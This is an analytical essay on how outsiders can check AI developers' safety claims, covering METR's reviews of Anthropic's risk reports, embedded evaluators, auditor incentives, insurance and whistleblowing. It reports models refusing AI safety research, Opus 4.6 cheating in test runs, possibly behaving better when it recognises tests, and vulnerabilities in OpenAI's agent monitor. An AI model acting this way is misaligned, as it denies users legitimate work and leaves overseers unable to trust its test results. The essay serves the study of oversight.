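The evidence that registers help comes from drug trials, which involve many patients and are hard to run in secret. But an evaluator working alone can test an AI model in an afternoon. They could try ten versions of a task informally and register only the one they expect the model to pass. To catch this, an inspector would have to compare the register with the company's computing logs.

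### Repeating the tests

An overseer who can run her own tests depends less on what the developer chooses to tell her. The AI Security Institute runs such tests for the British government. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report that earlier Claude models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. The refusals hadn't been a significant obstacle in the company's own work, but they were especially common when the institute tested the models. The institute may have set different tasks, but a reader who knew only about Anthropic's experience would have underestimated how often the models could refuse.

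In its own tests of how long a task Claude models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warns that this comparison isn't rigorous, because it used different equipment and ways of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR thought this was in tension with Anthropic's view that its efforts to make the model honest had largely worked.

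Outsiders can also test a developer's safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Even an honest report by OpenAI would not have revealed flaws the company didn't know about.

Outside testers tend to get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. A pass from a state institute that has to rush its tests deserves less confidence, like one from the half-hearted evaluator in the first example. If the institute can test a model only with the developer's consent, it also has a reason to avoid offending the developer. A legal right to test would remove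 that reason.

Even a well-equipped outside tester would miss some errors. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. If it does, a state institute using similar scenarios would get the same reassuring result as the developer and wrongly treat it as confirmation.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

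METR also reviews developers' reasoning without repeating every test. Its staff read the unredacted report, question the company and publish an opinion, so outsiders no longer have to take all the company's judgments on trust. Its first such review covered Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). The table compares several of Anthropic's claims with METR's findings on the same models.

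| Anthropic's claim | METR's finding |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 poses a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

METR rated 15 claims in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. The uncertain claim was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR also found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims, so it and Anthropic agreed much more about the conclusions than about how well the evidence supported them.

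#### The survey of 16 employees

METR was particularly critical of the evidence about how much Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey when it announced that the model couldn't do all the work of a junior researcher. In their final answers, none of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR points out that three of them had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thinks the follow-up may have put pressure on them, though it is very unsure how much.

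The yes-man model predicts such changes if employees can tell which answer the company hopes for. The changes could also have happened because five people misread the question. But even a friendly follow-up can bias a survey if the company queries only the unwelcome answers. Suppose two people wrongly answered yes and two wrongly answered no. If the company queried just the yes answers, it would correct only the mistakes that made the AI model look dangerous.

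When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, it found another error that made the model look safer. In summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

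Anthropic also made an error in the other direction, reporting that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company later told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

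#### How much METR's agreement is worth

These reviews are weaker evidence than the backchecks in Gujarat because METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied. METR also says it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence could not have informed the decision to release the model.

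The reviews improved the reports. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Comparing only the final documents therefore underestimates how much Anthropic and METR disagreed at first.

Anthropic could veto publication of the sabotage review. If a company vetoed critical reviews, the public would see only favourable ones. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, readers would have known that one was missing, unlike readers in Dye's model, who can't tell when something is missing. In the end, METR reworded only one minor point. It also read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and judged that publishing them wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

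METR has since extended its work to other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore doesn't have to assume the worst about every redaction.

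METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, so it still needs their goodwill. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce this dependence by commissioning reviews itself. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't done so. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

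### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see which tests the staff ran, how hard they tried and which results they left out of their reports. Depending on the terms of the arrangement, this would reduce both the hidden information and the hidden effort in the principal-agent models to a greater or lesser extent.

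Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's agreement with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
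|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Not specified | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes |

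OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Some of the terms make OpenAI's silence more informative. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers will then sometimes see a conclusion without its evidence and have to trust Apollo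 as they previously had to trust OpenAI, which is an improvement only if Apollo has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

Access also varies among Anthropic's evaluators. According to Reuters, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, but it has narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio would therefore be weaker evidence than one from METR, even if both were equally careful.

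An evaluator's other business with the developer could also bias its reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Chinese cities that gave unrelated contracts to the firms monitoring their air illustrate the risk. A harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee, though this doesn't mean it will be lenient.

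### Who should choose and pay the auditor

These arrangements are voluntary, and developers choose their evaluators. Several laws and proposals would instead have governments license private auditors, known as *independent verification organisations*. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, sets out both sides of the dispute.

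Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. Dean Ball supports a similar scheme, which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. The private regulators would have the expertise that agencies lack, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

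The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Auditors would then compete to give developers what they want, and some developers will want leniency, as some drivers did from the garages that tested emissions in New York. A government could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but it would first have to find out which certificates were wrong, and that is much harder when they cover the risk of a rare catastrophe than when they cover car exhaust.

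#### The laws and proposals so far

The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The essay, which predates the final vote, describes the bill as having failed that year. By the time it became law, legislators had removed the most controversial part of an early version, which would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its model, unless the person suing could show otherwise.

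The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much weaker. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill creating a state register of AI auditors.

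SB 813 lets an organisation accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a bonus for a favourable audit, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor next year. If an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years, a harsh report that drives the client away costs the auditor $5 million in fees. The agency will have to consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest, so it could set stricter limits on repeat business.

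According to AI Frontiers, a Connecticut law creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. This benefit gives developers a reason to undergo an audit, but it also gives them more reason to look for an easy one.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. These developers could no longer avoid bad news by refusing an audit, but they could still choose the auditor. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to external audits, but it is voluntary. OpenAI says its embedded evaluations support its commitments under the accord.

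### Making insurers bear the loss

The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to judge how dangerous a developer's systems were before setting a price, and it would lose money if it judged badly. If it underestimated the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim by one percentage point, it would undercharge by $10 million a year. An auditor who made the same mistake might lose nothing unless an accident happened and someone blamed the audit.

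Insurance therefore weakens the checker's incentive to please the developer. But the developer would probably still choose its insurer, and the lowest premium may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. A careless insurer could also collect premiums for years before a rare disaster exposed its mistake.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain why AI is difficult to insure. Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, but AI systems change too quickly for this to work well. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could lead to many claims at once. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in the insurance industry, think insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate on matters such as collecting data. The industry would benefit from such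 a market.

Even billions of dollars in cover would be too little for the worst cases. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurer would pay at most $2 billion. Preventing the disaster is worth $100 million a year to society but only $2 million to the insurer. The insurer will therefore care much more about common accidents than catastrophic ones. Trout and colleagues recommend special arrangements for catastrophes, such as government support or a fund that AI developers own together. Government support would move much of the loss to taxpayers, so it would weaken the insurer's reason to inspect carefully unless the insurer kept a substantial share.

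### When employees go outside the company

An employee may already know where to look, which auditors and insurers have to work out. A whistleblower also bypasses the executives and boards who might soften or withhold the news. But employees may not come forward if doing so would harm them personally.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. These figures are ranges because some details are unknown. Only 13% reported anonymously. Half first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but more than 80% made their last report outside.

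An employee can't use these figures to estimate the risk of retaliation, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, and retaliation may have helped make those cases famous. If 10% of all whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but their cases were 15 times as likely as other cases to become well known, about 62% of the well-known cases would involve it. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably rare in the sample because they are less likely to become famous. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent, so it can't show what would have persuaded them to speak.

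Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers, giving them anonymous channels and paying them perhaps 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, as some US financial regulators do. Suppose retaliation would cost an engineer $2 million in future earnings and she thinks it is 60% likely, so her expected loss is $1.2 million. If her report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine, and she would receive 20% of it, the fine would have to be $30 million for her to break even. An employee who also risked losing valuable shares would need a larger fine. The reward is a version of Levitt and Snyder's payment for warnings, paid by the government instead of the employer.

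Rewards that depend on fines work only when the company has broken a law. If it hasn't, an evaluator who thinks its conclusion rests on weak evidence gets no reward for saying so. He might still speak up for moral reasons, but he would need someone outside the company who could understand the evidence and act on it.

#### Confidential reports of incidents

Employees may report more if nobody uses their reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and railways. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

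They regard NASA's aviation reporting system as the best example of a voluntary system, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work, and an independent agency has less reason to avoid them. For AI, such a system could collect near misses that fall outside the legal definitions of a critical safety incident, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but harms nobody.

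Wei and Heim rely on case studies, so they can't show how many more reports AI employees would make. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have seen the same fault at an airport, while perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular AI test. Even without names, a detailed account could reveal its author, and removing enough detail to protect the author could make the report useless to other developers.
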